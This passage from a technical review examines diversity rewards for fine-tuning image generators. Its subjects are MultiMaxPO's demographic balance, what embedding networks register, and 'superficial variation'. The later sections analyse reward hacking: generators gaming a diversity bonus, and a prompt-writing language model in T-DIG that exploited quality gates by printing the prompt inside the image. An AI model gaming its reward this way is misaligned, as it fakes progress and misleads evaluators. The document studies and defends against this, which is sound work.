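
MultiMaxPO's gain over the base model is slightly larger on the held-out measures than on the training scorer, so the gain isn't just an artefact of CLIP. According to FairFace, the White share fell from 57% to 27%, while the Black share rose from 3% to 8%, the Indian share from 6% to 14%, and the Latino share from 24% to 31%. CLIP may have contributed to the Latino increase, because it misclassified 212 of 500 White faces as Latino in a check on real photographs.

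Image quality didn't fall, although this experiment had no quality reward. Weak Guidance, which changes only how the model samples, reached a FairFace score of 0.738, but its prompt match dropped from 0.222 to 0.156. MultiMaxPO's prompt match was 0.225.

The gain depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The test prompts follow almost the same pattern as the training prompts ("a photo of the face of a ..."). When the prompt instead asked for "a portrait of" someone in the same occupation, MultiMaxPO raised the FairFace score only from 0.458 to 0.571, and count-based GRPO raised it to 0.514. Two other wordings also reduced MultiMaxPO's gain to about 0.11.

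MultiMaxPO still scored highest with ten categories that combine race and gender. Its FairFace score was 0.746, compared with 0.592 for count-based GRPO and 0.530 for the base model.

### Why the count-based reward did worse

Onoda and colleagues suggest that counting fails because a single label discards partial evidence, but their results show that this can't be the only reason. In the group of four, the purple image would count as a third red one and lose reward, even though it is the closest to blue. Summing the soft scores keeps this partial evidence, yet when they replaced the hard counts with these sums, the FairFace score was 0.557, compared with 0.578 for hard counts in the same run.

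The clipping may also have weakened the baseline. To keep the logarithm finite, the researchers add a millionth to each count, so an empty category contributes about 16.6 to the average over categories. If 13 of 16 images are White, three are Latino and the other three categories are empty, the rewards before clipping are −11.4 and −8.5. Clipping raises both to −5, so GRPO gives every image an advantage of zero. By the same calculation, a group that lacks five or more of the ten combined categories provides no training signal. The base model's test batches contained only 4.5 of the ten on average. But soft counts rarely come near zero and still did no better, so clipping can't fully explain the five-category result either.

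A third version treated the soft scores as probabilities and rewarded the chance that at least one image belongs to each category, using leave-one-out credit. It scored 0.576, possibly because low scores add up under this reward. If 16 images each score 0.1 for a category, the category counts as 81% covered, whereas the maximum is still 0.1. MultiMaxPO also differs in averaging over smaller sets and rescaling each category, and the experiments don't separate these effects.

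### Balance across prompts and within a prompt

The Fairness Score pools images from all 200 prompts, so a model could score well by showing only Asian engineers and only Black teachers. Coverage within each prompt's batch of 16 images improved much less. All five categories appeared in 19% of MultiMaxPO's batches, compared with 9% for the base model and 17% for count-based GRPO. A generator that chose uniformly among the categories would include all five in 86% of batches. The average number of categories per batch rose only from 3.3 to 3.7.

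Uneven pooled shares explain only part of the shortfall. If every prompt had MultiMaxPO's pooled mix, about 65% of batches would contain all five categories. In fact 19% do, so the mix still differs greatly between occupations. The base model's pooled mix would give 20%, so the gap between pooled and within-prompt variety grew during training.

The reward applies within a prompt, so this was probably caused by the training prompts, which describe people without mentioning their work. Training may have shifted the overall mix without removing the associations between particular occupations and groups.

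An experiment on gender supports this explanation. FLUX.1-dev produced 91% women for a sample of the neutral training prompts but 65% men for the occupation prompts. Training on the neutral prompts increased the share of those prompts that yielded both genders from 48% to 62%. It didn't improve gender balance on the occupation prompts, which scored 0.705 before and 0.701 after. Training on 1,000 prompts about other occupations raised that score to 0.795.

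MultiMaxPO's gains in racial balance were also smaller on FLUX.1-dev. It raised the FairFace score for the five categories from 0.387 to 0.581, while count-based GRPO reached 0.474. MultiMaxPO's three runs varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 0.076. Each update used 32 images, compared with 256 for SD3.5-M, which may account for some of the difference.

### How large the sets should be

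Equal shares are optimal for any k above 1, but k still affects training. The table gives Fairness Scores from single runs on SD3.5-M with the five categories.

| Set size k | FairFace | Qwen2.5-VL | CLIP (training scorer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.517 | 0.275 | 0.440 |
| 3 | 0.683 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| 5 | 0.773 | 0.642 | 0.664 |
| 7 | 0.759 | 0.635 | 0.683 |
| 13 | 0.759 | 0.629 | 0.703 |

Beyond k = 5, the score from the training scorer keeps rising while scores from the other two level off or fall slightly. The extra gain therefore seems to exploit specifics of how CLIP scores images. Onoda and colleagues set k to the number of categories, the smallest set size that allows one image of each.

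The improvement from k = 1 to k = 5 fits a calculation in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* of how sharply the objective curves around the equal split. For D categories, the curvature is k(k − 1)(1 − 1/D)^(k−2). With five categories, this is 2 at k = 2, about 10 at k = 5, and peaks at about 15 near k = 10. With small sets, the optimum is the same but the objective favours it less strongly. With very large sets, almost every set already contains each category, so evening out the shares further gains little.

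### What a list of categories leaves out

Like the skin-tone targets described earlier, MultiMaxPO rewards coverage only of categories that someone lists and a scorer can measure. Two images of the same category don't earn more for different poses or backgrounds unless those features affect the scores. Adding categories also requires more images per prompt, because k grows with the list and each group must contain more than k images.

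As in DiverseGRPO and GARDO, the trainer can reward a category only after it appears in training, though a faint example can be enough to start with, as with the purple image.

The list also reflects a judgment about what the output should contain. The five categories omit Middle Eastern, Indigenous and multiracial people, among others, and the binary gender labels omit non-binary people. Equal shares may suit a prompt for "an underwriter", but Onoda and colleagues note that they don't suit prompts whose context implies a particular group. All the reported gains rely on automatic labels, since the experiments included no human evaluation.

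## Which differences an embedding registers

MultiMaxPO works from a written list of categories, whereas in distance-based bonuses the network that supplies the embeddings determines which differences earn a reward. *The Vendi Score* (2022) describes the result of the measure it introduced as diversity "with respect to a specific similarity function". Diversity measured with distances, clusters or determinants also depends on the similarity function used.

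Researchers built most embedding networks for purposes other than measuring diversity, such as matching images to captions or spotting copied photographs. A network tends to keep the information its training task required and may discard the rest.

### What each network learned to match

CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images. Training moves an image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Captions usually mention the objects and often the setting, but seldom the angle of a head, so distances between CLIP embeddings should depend more on objects and settings than on pose.

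DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone through self-supervision, in which a network learns to give similar embeddings to different crops and altered versions of the same image. The network produces a summary vector for the whole image and a vector for each patch, a small square of the image. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) describes DINOv3 as capturing visual structure and low-level patterns, and CLIP as capturing concepts that language expresses. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) calls DINOv2's summary vector strong on categories but weak on attributes that captions name. Only three of 15 attributes passed the paper's screening test: whether something is alive, its real size, and whether one could move through the scene.

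DreamSim combines versions of DINO and CLIP, fine-tuned on human judgments of which pictures look alike. LPIPS was also trained on human judgments, but *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026) explains that DreamSim's training pictures varied in high-level ways, while LPIPS's varied in low-level distortions.

SSCD was trained to detect copies. Its training treats a photograph and its cropped, recolored or overlaid versions as the same picture, and any other photograph as different, even one of the same subject. Inception was trained to sort photographs into object classes, so its training did little to preserve details that don't help identify the object.

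SSIM and LPIPS compare two images location by location. *ChartE³* (2026) lists the three things SSIM compares: luminance, contrast and structure. LPIPS compares the features φ that an image classifier computes at several layers. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Emotion Editing* (2026) gives the formula, which in simplified notation is

LPIPS = sum over layers of [average over locations of ‖w · (φ(x_1) − φ(x_2))‖²]

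where w holds learned weights. If a face moves sideways by a tenth of the frame, the features differ at many locations although the face is the same.

### Tests of background, color, viewpoint and count

An embedding's training task only roughly predicts which differences it registers. DINO turned out to respond to color more than CLIP does, even though its training includes random color changes that should make it less sensitive to color. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained both kinds of network on the same 10 million images with the same architecture. They then looked for image pairs with a similarity above 0.8 in one network and below 0.5 in the other. Pairs that were close only in CLIP showed the same kind of object or the same written text, often in different styles. Pairs that were close only in DINO shared colors and styles. DINO was also less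 affected than CLIP by changes of orientation. They tested the original DINO, so DINOv2 and DINOv3 may behave differently.

An image's background clearly affects its embedding in networks trained on captions. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) measured how far the average embedding of a bird shifts when its background changes, relative to the normal spread of the embeddings. The shift was about ten times as large in unmodified vision-language models as in a version trained to ignore backgrounds. The test did not compare the effect of backgrounds with that of poses. *MAPS* (2026) varied rendered 3D scenes one factor at a time and found that image classifiers differ markedly in their sensitivity to light and to the saturation of the background. Results for one network may therefore not hold for another.

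Ding (2026) tested viewpoint in *Beyond the Training Cameras* by rendering pairs of objects whose centres stayed at the same pixels while the camera moved around them. A linear formula fitted to the features at the two objects recovered the camera's direction to within a few degrees in all eight networks tested, including CLIP and DINOv2. In seven of them, the error was only 6 to 8 degrees even at camera positions outside the range used for fitting.

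An embedding can encode a difference, such as viewpoint, that barely affects the distances between images. Suppose each embedding has length 1 and viewpoint accounts for a component of length 0.1, which points one way for a front view and the opposite way for a back view. A classifier trained on the embeddings can separate the two views perfectly, yet if the views differ only in this component, the cosine distance between them is only 0.02. A diversity bonus based on that distance would barely reward the change in viewpoint.

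The evidence on count has the same limitation. *CLAY* (2026) adjusts vision-language embeddings to emphasise a chosen condition. After this adjustment, the features for the numbers 1 to 10 line up in order. Distances between the unadjusted embeddings may still give number very little weight.

Comparing textures gives indirect evidence about layout, because two crops from one texture contain the same material in different places. In *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026), DreamSim was more consistent than the other perceptual metrics, including LPIPS, in rating such crops as closer to each other than to a synthetic imitation. It therefore seems less sensitive to rearranged detail.

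*Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) reports the test closest to a diversity bonus. People compared two sets of eight images and judged which varied more in a named attribute, such as the color of an apple. Vendi scores computed from several networks' embeddings matched these judgments about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and the networks did not differ significantly. When people's counts of the attribute's values differed by more than four between the sets, agreement rose to about 80%, and Inception, DINOv2 and another image classifier did best.

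Inception did poorly on sets built to vary one attribute while holding another fixed. Albuquerque and colleagues suggest that its features work for detecting near-identical images but fail when, for example, the background changes and the animal stays the same.

### Four backgrounds or four poses

Suppose one group contains four portraits with the same face and pose but different backgrounds (a forest, a kitchen, a beach and a street). A second group shows the same face in four poses in front of the same wall. Someone who wants different portraits would probably prefer the second group. The table shows which group each measure would likely score as more varied. These predictions are inferred from the training tasks and the tests above and have not been measured.

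| Measure | Expected to score higher | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Four backgrounds | Captions name settings more often than head angles |
| DINOv2 and DINOv3, summary vector | Four backgrounds, probably | The subject's category is constant, and the original DINO was tolerant of orientation |
| Inception | Unclear | Pose doesn't change the object class, but objects in the background might |
| SSIM, LPIPS and patch features | Depends on the framing | They add up changes over all locations |
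| SSCD | Four poses, if the wall is plain | The first group resembles one cut-out person pasted onto new scenes |
| DreamSim | Four poses, with low confidence | People who compare portraits probably look at the person first |

Suppose a measure compares images location by location, every changed location adds the same amount to the score, and a new pose changes only the area the person occupies. In a half-length portrait where the background fills 60% of the frame, four images with different backgrounds score 0.6 and four with different poses score 0.4. In a close-up where the background fills 30%, the scores are 0.3 and 0.7. The same measure would favor new backgrounds for half-length portraits and new poses for close-ups.

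The second group also contains a repeated region, the wall, so SSCD's result depends on what the wall looks like. SSCD could register a distinctive mural behind every pose as copied content.

*Controlling Embedding Spaces with Text-Conditioned Transformations* (2026) explains why such predictions are uncertain. Embeddings mix background, style and angle, so it is hard to tell beforehand whether a photograph of a corgi on a plain background will rank above a painting of a Labrador from a similar angle. A trainer can find out for a particular prompt by building both kinds of group and scoring them before training. Li and colleagues' temperature sampling could supply some of the images. Raising the temperature in the first third of the denoising steps varies the composition, while raising it in the last third changes only fine details.

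People also need to know which kind of variety to look for. One of the ten tests by Albuquerque and colleagues used animals and backgrounds. Annotators comparing sets of four images gave the intended answer in 30.0% of comparisons when the instructions did not name the attribute, and in 82.5% when the instructions did.

### Seven objectives for the same generator

Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, compared the images produced by directly maximising different diversity measures. Their method changes the sampling, not the generator's weights. It draws four starting noises for one prompt, generates an image from each, and computes a diversity score and a quality score. It then backpropagates through the generator to find how to change each noise to raise the scores, and repeats. A penalty keeps the length of the noise vectors typical of Gaussian noise.

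The main comparison used SDXL-Turbo, a generator that needs very few denoising steps, with prompts from GenEval. All seven objectives raised all the diversity measures. The table shows how well each objective's gains carried over to other measures. For example, optimising DreamSim distance raised LPIPS by 68% as much as optimising LPIPS itself did. The percentages are calculated from the reported averages.

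| Objective | DINOv2 patches | DreamSim | LPIPS | Color histogram | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 patches | 100% | 44% | 75% | 25% | 83% |
| DreamSim | 43% | 100% | 68% | 29% | 46% |
| LPIPS | 30% | 26% | 100% | 18% | 14% |
| Color histogram | 24% | 30% | 40% | 100% | 17% |
| Low-resolution pixels | 32% | 22% | 60% | 18% | 16% |
| Determinant | 65% | 44% | 65% | 27% | 100% |
| Vendi score | 67% | 46% | 67% | 26% | 100% |

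In Harrington and colleagues' experiments, optimising DINOv2 features achieved most of the possible gain in LPIPS, but optimising LPIPS achieved only 14% of the possible gain in the Vendi score, which here uses DINOv2's summary vectors. This is probably because a different kind of handbag also has different edges and colors, whereas edges and colors can change while the handbag stays the same. The exact figures depend on the settings, because the experiments used different weights, step limits and stopping points for different objectives.

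With the determinant objective, objects varied in shape, pose, color and background. The color-histogram objective tended to produce plain backgrounds, because large areas of different solid colors efficiently maximise the distance between histograms. DreamSim sometimes led to blurred images. LPIPS changed existing features but didn't restore missing content, so if the first images lacked a requested surfboard, so did the optimised ones. The low-resolution pixel objective gave the lowest PickScore of the seven objectives, 0.208, compared with 0.224 before optimisation.

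In a user study, people found the sets from the determinant and Vendi objectives more varied than those from the pairwise DINOv2 patch objective. Harrington and colleagues credit the set-level formulas, saying that a single very different image can't raise a set-level score. That claim is too strong, since changing one of four identical images can raise the Vendi score from 1 to as much as 1.75. The two set-level objectives also used summary vectors instead of patches, which may be why people found their sets more varied.

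These results are only a partial guide to reward fine-tuning. Noise optimisation follows the encoder's gradient directly, whereas GRPO can only reinforce images that the model generates, so an artefact such as blur may take longer to appear with GRPO. Noise optimisation also benefits only the images it produces, so it must be run again for every new set, at 0.345 seconds per iteration for SDXL-Turbo and 1.09 seconds for the larger Flux.1 [schnell].

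### Patch vectors or a summary vector

Patch distance compares the vectors at matching positions and averages the results:

distance = average over patches p of [1 − cosine similarity of f_p(x_1) and f_p(x_2)]

*Composing People Together* (2026) uses this recipe and discards the summary vector. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* uses patch vectors for pairwise distance and summary vectors for the Vendi score.

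Patch distance increases when furniture in a picture is rearranged, but also when the whole picture shifts slightly. A summary vector is less sensitive to position, so it is better suited to rewarding different kinds of subject than different layouts.

The choice between patch and summary vectors also changes the scale of the distances. Before optimisation, the SDXL-Turbo images had an average patch distance of 0.588. Their Vendi score of 2.0 corresponds to a distance of about 0.25 between summary vectors, if all pairs are equally similar. A trainer who switches between the two in DINOv2 would therefore have to adjust λ, unless the method rescales distances as DRIFT does.

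### Kernel width

Trainers who start from distances rather than cosine similarities often convert them with DiverseGRPO's affinity formula, exp(−d² / 2σ²), where d is the distance and σ is the kernel width. The table shows the Vendi score of four images that are all the same distance apart. A distance of 0.25 is close to the average DreamSim distance between the unoptimised SDXL-Turbo images, and 0.05 represents near-copies.

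| Kernel width σ | Vendi score at distance 0.25 | Vendi score at distance 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

With σ = 0.1, ordinary samples reach the maximum score of 4, so more variety can't raise the score. With σ = 1, ordinary samples and near-copies score almost the same. The middle value separates their scores and keeps ordinary samples below the maximum.

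A common rule sets σ to the median distance between images. For a diversity bonus, the trainer should compute that median once, from the base model's images. If σ were recomputed for each new group, it would shrink as the images became more alike, and the score would barely fall. Different encoders need different values of σ, and different prompts may too, since portraits lie closer together than pictures of "an animal".

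### Cropping to the subject

In the portrait example, the trainer could detect the person, remove the surroundings and embed only the person. The four portraits that differ only in background would then score close to zero under any of the encoders, while the four that differ in pose would keep whatever distance the encoder gives to pose. Cropping alone leaves some background around the head, so replacing the background with a uniform color would work better.

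Selecting only the patches that cover the face would be less reliable, because in networks like DINOv2 every patch vector also depends on the rest of the image. A forest behind the head can still affect the vectors for the face.

If the trainer crops each image to its subject and enlarges every crop to the same size, the bonus no longer registers the subject's position and scale. Some prompts, such as "a living room", have no single subject to crop to. A trainer who wants variety in both the subject and the setting could compute two distances, one on the crop and one on the full image, and weight them separately.

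### Conditioning on the prompt or on an attribute

An embedding can also depend on text, such as "pose of the head". *FocalLens* (2025) conditions its embeddings on color, shape or both, and scored more than 10 points higher than CLIP on an image retrieval test of those attributes. Wang and colleagues collected about a million human judgments on triplets of images, each about a named aspect such as pose, lighting or background. Even the strongest vision-language models often disagreed with people, and a model fine-tuned on the judgments agreed with them considerably more.

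Prompting an existing model with text about an attribute may not be enough to make its embeddings register that attribute. Albuquerque and colleagues computed Vendi scores from the embeddings of PaLI, a vision-language model, after asking it about the relevant attribute. This was not consistently better than asking it the unrelated question of where the Eiffel Tower is, so the embeddings seem to have depended mainly on the image.

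*Scendi Score* (2024) is a diversity score for CLIP embeddings that conditions on the whole prompt. It uses a matrix operation to remove the variation in the images that their prompts explain, which is useful when a collection mixes many prompts. In a GRPO group every image has the same prompt, so the prompt can't explain any of the variation between them, and the trainer still has to specify which attributes matter.

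GRADE, which *Composing People Together* also uses, avoids embeddings. It derives questions from the prompt, has a vision-language model choose an answer for each image, and measures how evenly the answers are spread. A question about which way the face points would distinguish the four poses but not the four backgrounds. However, as with MultiMaxPO's categories, variety that no question covers would earn no reward.

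### Cost per training step

An ordinary encoder runs once per image, so a group of 24 needs 24 runs. Computing the 276 pairwise similarities afterwards takes little time. GRPO uses only the score, so the trainer doesn't have to compute gradients through the encoder. Generating an image takes many runs of a large network, so one more run to embed it should add little time. The full DreamSim ensemble uses three networks per image, but Harrington and colleagues used a version with only one.

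LPIPS also runs its network once per image, but it then compares whole feature maps for every pair, which takes more memory and time than comparing single vectors.

Models that read two images together need much more computation. Wang and colleagues tested one design that embeds each image separately and another that processes both images and the named aspect together. The second agreed best with human judgments, but comparing every pair in a group of 24 images would take 276 runs of a vision-language model instead of 24. A trainer could use the first design for the bonus and keep the second for occasional checks, which would also make the second closer to a held-out measure.

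## Superficial variation as a way of gaming the bonus

A generator can raise a distance bonus by learning new poses or by putting the same person in front of different walls. Superficial variation here means variation that raises the measure used in training without increasing variety in composition, pose, viewpoint or subject.

Those four aspects are a reasonable default, but they don't suit every user. In *T-DIG*, Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) showed people images for a prompt about a group at a table with laptops and books, and asked what they would like to vary. One wanted different laptops and camera angles, another wanted the people to do different things, and a third wanted different ethnicities. A change of background isn't superficial if the user asked for it.

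### Three ways to raise the measure

The easiest way to game the bonus is to make real differences that barely lower the quality reward, such as a new background or tint. Suppose a new background adds 0.20 to an image's distance from the others in its set and leaves the quality reward unchanged, while a new pose adds 0.10 and lowers the quality reward by 0.05. With λ = 0.5, the new background raises the total reward by 0.10 and the new pose doesn't raise it at all. With λ = 1, the pose raises it by 0.05, but the background raises it by 0.20. A larger λ therefore makes new poses worthwhile without removing the preference for new backgrounds.

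Damaged or off-prompt images also raise the diversity measure, because they lie far from the other images in their group. The incentive to produce them is strongest on hard prompts. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), a paper on language models, notes that a diversity reward is much easier to get than a reward for correct answers, especially on hard problems. The same can happen with images. If all 24 images in a group fail the prompt and score zero, their quality advantages are also zero, and an added diversity bonus trains the model to produce more varied failures.

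Finally, some changes that people barely see, such as a faint texture or a slight shift in tone, still move the embedding. GRPO doesn't follow the encoder's gradient, so it can only find such changes by chance. But a method that rescales distances within each group, or always splits a group into a fixed number of clusters, can give a large bonus to a tiny difference. The clearest sign of this gaming comes from MultiMaxPO, where the training scorer's result kept rising with larger sets after two held-out scorers had levelled off, but nobody checked whether people could see what had changed.

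### Which safeguard stops which form

Each common safeguard works against some of these forms and not others. The table shows what to expect from how they work.

| Safeguard | Cheap real differences | Damaged or off-prompt images | Barely visible changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on distance | No help, and can make it worse | Limits the gain | Little help |
| Extra weight only for above-average images | No help | Helps if the quality reward detects the damage | No help |
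| Minimum quality or prompt match | No help | Helps if the quality score detects the damage | No help |
| Listed categories | Helps if the list leaves out backgrounds and tints | Needs a quality score as well | Helps if the scorer is robust |

An upper bound can worsen the problem of superficial variation because it applies to the total distance. If new backgrounds alone bring every image up to the bound, a new pose adds nothing to the bonus. This is probably rare in DRIFT, whose bound lies above the base models' average distances, but lowering the bound to exclude distorted images makes it more likely.

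GARDO's rule of weighting only above-average images doesn't prevent gaming through backgrounds either. A well-drawn portrait with a new background has a positive advantage, and it keeps more of that advantage the further the background moves the image's embedding.

Quality gates work best when answers can be checked for correctness. The language-model method in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* gives a capped diversity reward, and only to correct answers. Images usually can't be checked this way, so the gate relies on another learned score, which training can also exploit. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models reached high scores with unrealistic, artifact-heavy images under a wide range of rewards.

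Khanuja and colleagues had to add one gate after another. Their method leaves the image generator frozen and trains a language model to write a set of prompts, so that the images vary along an axis the user names, such as artistic style. The reward is a Vendi score computed from the embeddings of TPIPS, a network that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on human judgments of similarity in a named respect. The first gate penalises images that match the original prompt less well than ordinary samples do:

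penalty = average over images of max(0, τ − match score)

where τ is the average match score of ordinary samples for that prompt. Setting τ separately for each prompt avoids penalising prompts that the generator already handled badly.

This gate didn't stop the language model from raising the match score by asking the generator to print the prompt as a caption inside the picture, so Khanuja and colleagues added a similar penalty based on HPSv3, the preference score. The language model also learned to write overly detailed prompts, which made the images differ in ways the user hadn't asked for. A length penalty discourages this. In a version that edits existing images, the language model could earn the diversity reward by replacing the whole picture, so they penalise large distances from the original under DreamSim, a measure that other methods try to raise.

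GARDO's selective KL penalty is another kind of gate. Each image is scored by the share of the batch it beats on the training reward, minus the average share it beats on two other quality scores. The penalty applies to roughly the top tenth of images by this difference. For example, a shop sign with legible text and a blurred background might beat 90% of the batch on text rendering but only 20% and 30% on the other two scores, a difference of 0.65. The method catches images that rank much higher on the training reward than on the other scores, but it would miss a clean portrait that differs from the other portraits only in its background.

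### DRIFT on trained and held-out measures

If a bonus produces only superficial variation, the measure it rewards should rise much more than measures based on other features. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu et al.) reports four diversity measures, and DRIFT trains on the first, DreamSim distance. The table gives DRIFT's gains, calculated from the published averages, over plain GRPO in one setting and over GRPO with a KL penalty in all four settings.

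| Model and quality reward | Baseline | DreamSim (trained) | CLIP diversity | Recall | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, PickScore | GRPO | +50% | +29% | +49% | +22% |
| SD1.5, PickScore | GRPO with KL | +37% | +30% | +1% | +3% |
| SD1.5, HPSv2 | GRPO with KL | +32% | +28% | +7% | +4% |
| SD3.5-M, PickScore | GRPO with KL | +17% | +14% | +107% | +13% |
| SD3.5-M, HPSv2 | GRPO with KL | +11% | +13% | −2% | +9% |

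DRIFT's gains over plain GRPO extend well beyond DreamSim, so its extra variety isn't just a quirk of that network. In the second row, however, its advantage over GRPO with a KL penalty nearly disappears on recall and the Vendi score, and its lead in recall (0.297 against 0.295) is smaller than the reported spread of either figure. The same pattern appeared when Liu and colleagues repeated the PickScore test on SD1.5 with 100 prompts instead of 40. DRIFT led by 33% on DreamSim and 40% on CLIP diversity, but by only 1% on recall and 3% on the Vendi score.

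The 30% gain in CLIP diversity could still come from superficial variation, because DreamSim's embedding combines CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO features. Raising DreamSim distance is therefore likely to raise CLIP distance too, whatever changed in the pictures. The paper's appendix doesn't name the encoder used for recall or the Vendi score, so these measures may also share features with the reward.

Recall also has the problem that it measures variety only relative to the base model. Liu and colleagues draw a sphere around each fine-tuned image, reaching to its tenth-nearest neighbour among the fine-tuned images, and count the base model's images that fall inside at least one sphere. The base model therefore scores exactly 1. A KL penalty should help recall directly because it discourages moving away from the base model. A good new pose that the base model never produced does not raise recall.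 Damaged images can also inflate recall, because an isolated image has distant neighbours and therefore a large sphere.

The Vendi score pools images from all the prompts, so it can stay flat even when variety within each prompt grows. In a simplified calculation where all embeddings have length 1 and the Vendi score uses the same embeddings as the distance, the DreamSim figures correspond to an average similarity within a prompt of 0.79 for GRPO with KL and 0.715 for DRIFT. If images from different prompts have a similarity of 0.45, the pooled Vendi score would be 43.7 for GRPO with KL, which matches its published score, and 59 for DRIFT. The similarity between prompts would have to rise to about 0.515 to give DRIFT its published score of 44.9.

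The Vendi score may therefore be flat because DRIFT's images vary more within each prompt but share more of a common style across prompts. Or the unnamed encoder may capture little of the variation DRIFT added. The published figures can't distinguish between these explanations, but a Vendi score computed within each prompt could.

The quality rewards further complicate the comparison. The table in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* lists a reward of 0.919 for DRIFT and only 0.550 for GRPO with KL. Diversity usually falls as reward rises, so equal diversity at a much higher reward would be a success. However, Liu and colleagues say that the table reports diversity gains at matched reward and reward gains at matched diversity. If so, DRIFT's small leads on recall and the Vendi score already come from checkpoints with similar rewards, and the higher reward doesn't make those leads more impressive. The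 reward comparison also matches models on DreamSim diversity, so any superficial variation in that measure would exaggerate DRIFT's reward gain.

On SD3.5-M, the held-out measures mostly rise along with DreamSim, the measure used in training. The Vendi score rises by 9% to 13%, compared with 11% to 17% for DreamSim, and recall doubles with PickScore, though from a low base of 0.08. A larger test on 200 prompts is less favorable with HPSv2, where DRIFT's Vendi score of 40.11 is slightly below the 40.23 of GRPO with KL. GRPO with KL also scores exactly 40.23 with PickScore, although every other fine-tuned method scores much lower with HPSv2 than with PickScore, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

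### Whether GARDO and DiverseGRPO show the same gap

Liu and colleagues ran GARDO and DiverseGRPO through the same tests. On SD1.5 with PickScore, GARDO had 10% more DreamSim diversity than GRPO with a KL penalty, but 9% less recall and a 4% lower Vendi score. DiverseGRPO had 8% more DreamSim diversity than the same baseline, but 7% less recall and a 5% lower Vendi score. On SD3.5-M with PickScore, both methods beat the baseline on all four measures.

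GARDO trains on DINOv3, not DreamSim, but it still does better on DreamSim than on recall and the Vendi score, so the gap can't come only from gaming the DreamSim network. This argument isn't conclusive, because DreamSim includes features from the original DINO, a relative of DINOv3. Part of the gap probably comes from the pooling of prompts and from the way recall favors KL penalties.

GARDO's own evaluation provides less evidence about superficial variation, because He and colleagues measure diversity with DINOv3, the same network they use for the diversity term in training. The results table lists diversity under "Unseen Tasks", where the prompts are new. The formula also changes, from distance to the nearest sibling in training to average distance in the test, but a background that moves the DINOv3 embedding raises both. The 25% gain from the diversity term on GenEval could therefore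 come largely from new backgrounds, although the higher HPSv3 score is evidence against damaged images.

DiverseGRPO also trains and tests on DreamSim. It reports gains of 7% to 184% on three held-out measures, FID, BeyondFID and SSIM. These gains are weaker evidence against gaming than held-out gains normally are, because all three scores improve as the output gets closer to the base model's, and the method's early-step constraint enforces that closeness. The base model without fine-tuning would score best on all three, however varied or repetitive its output is.

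Staying close to the base model preserves some of the poses and viewpoints it already produced, so the gains have some relevance. The elephant that keeps appearing in side view is more direct evidence that fine-tuning can preserve viewpoint, but it is a single example.

### What people have rated

Liu and colleagues claim that DRIFT's variety extends beyond texture and color to structure and composition. They support this with grids of example images, one of which shows ten selected samples per method, but they ran no study with human raters. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026), another paper on reward fine-tuning, has a human study that rates five qualities, including aesthetic appeal and fine detail, but not variety. Only a figure supports its claim of greater diversity in posture, color and form.

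The DiverseGRPO project page reports that people preferred the diversity of the method's images, but an overall preference doesn't show whether they noticed new poses or new backgrounds. No study seems to have directly measured layout, pose or object position in a generator trained with a diversity bonus.

The closest human evidence comes from *T-DIG*, which keeps its generator frozen. Khanuja and colleagues had 58 participants write 405 pairs, each consisting of a prompt and an axis of variation. Other people then compared sets of four images, rating each set from 1 to 10 on how much it varied along the requested axis and how well it matched the prompt. They rated T-DIG's sets as more varied in 64% to 96% of cases, depending on the competing method. A set-level Vendi reward can therefore produce differences that people asked for and can see, at least when a language model makes the changes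 through prompts and the embedding depends on the requested axis.

The same experiment shows how much general diversity can differ from the diversity a user wants. CADS, which adds noise to the prompt embedding during sampling, came close to T-DIG on general diversity in DINOv2 features and beat it on DreamSim for some generators. But it raised the TPIPS score, which measures diversity along the requested axis, by 0.08 to 0.17, compared with 0.14 to 0.26 for T-DIG. Khanuja and colleagues conclude that very little of CADS's variation lies along the requested axis. This is an overstatement, since CADS still reached 1.8 times the axis score of ordinary sampling, compared with 2.3 times for T-DIG. T-DIG also has an advantage on TPIPS because it trains on that score.

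CADS isn't trained on DreamSim, so its DreamSim score can't be the result of training that games the measure. If CADS can still score higher than a method that does better on the requested axis, a rise in DreamSim diversity after training is weak evidence that any particular kind of variety has increased.

### A test that would decide the matter

A decisive test would compare a model trained with a bonus and one trained without it, at equal quality. *iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) provides a precedent for matching by comparing methods' prompt-matching scores at each level of diversity. It also reports that competing methods become cartoonish and over-saturated as the reward rises. Checkpoints should therefore match on both the training reward and a second quality score that neither model trained on. Matching on DreamSim diversity would undermine the comparison if the bonus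 uses DreamSim.

The test could use 60 prompts that neither model trained on. Each model would generate 12 images per prompt from the same 12 starting noises, and every image would be kept. The test would need three measurements.

1. Blind sorting. People receive the 24 images for a prompt in random order, without knowing which model made them, and sort them into piles of the same kind. Mixing the two models' images makes each sorter apply one standard to both. Different people sort by pose and viewpoint, by composition, by subject, and by background and color. The instructions name the aspect to sort by, much as the human evaluation designed by Albuquerque and colleagues pairs each prompt with a factor of variation. Sorters set damaged and off-prompt images aside.
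2. Object boxes. A detector draws a box around each requested object. The difference between two layouts is 1 minus the boxes' shared area divided by their combined area. For a square box half as wide as the frame, this is 0 if the object stays in place, 0.33 if it moves sideways by a tenth of the frame, and 1 if it moves to the other half.
3. An unseen encoder. A network with no part in the reward supplies embeddings for a Vendi score, computed separately for each prompt. For DRIFT, that excludes CLIP and DINO as well as DreamSim.

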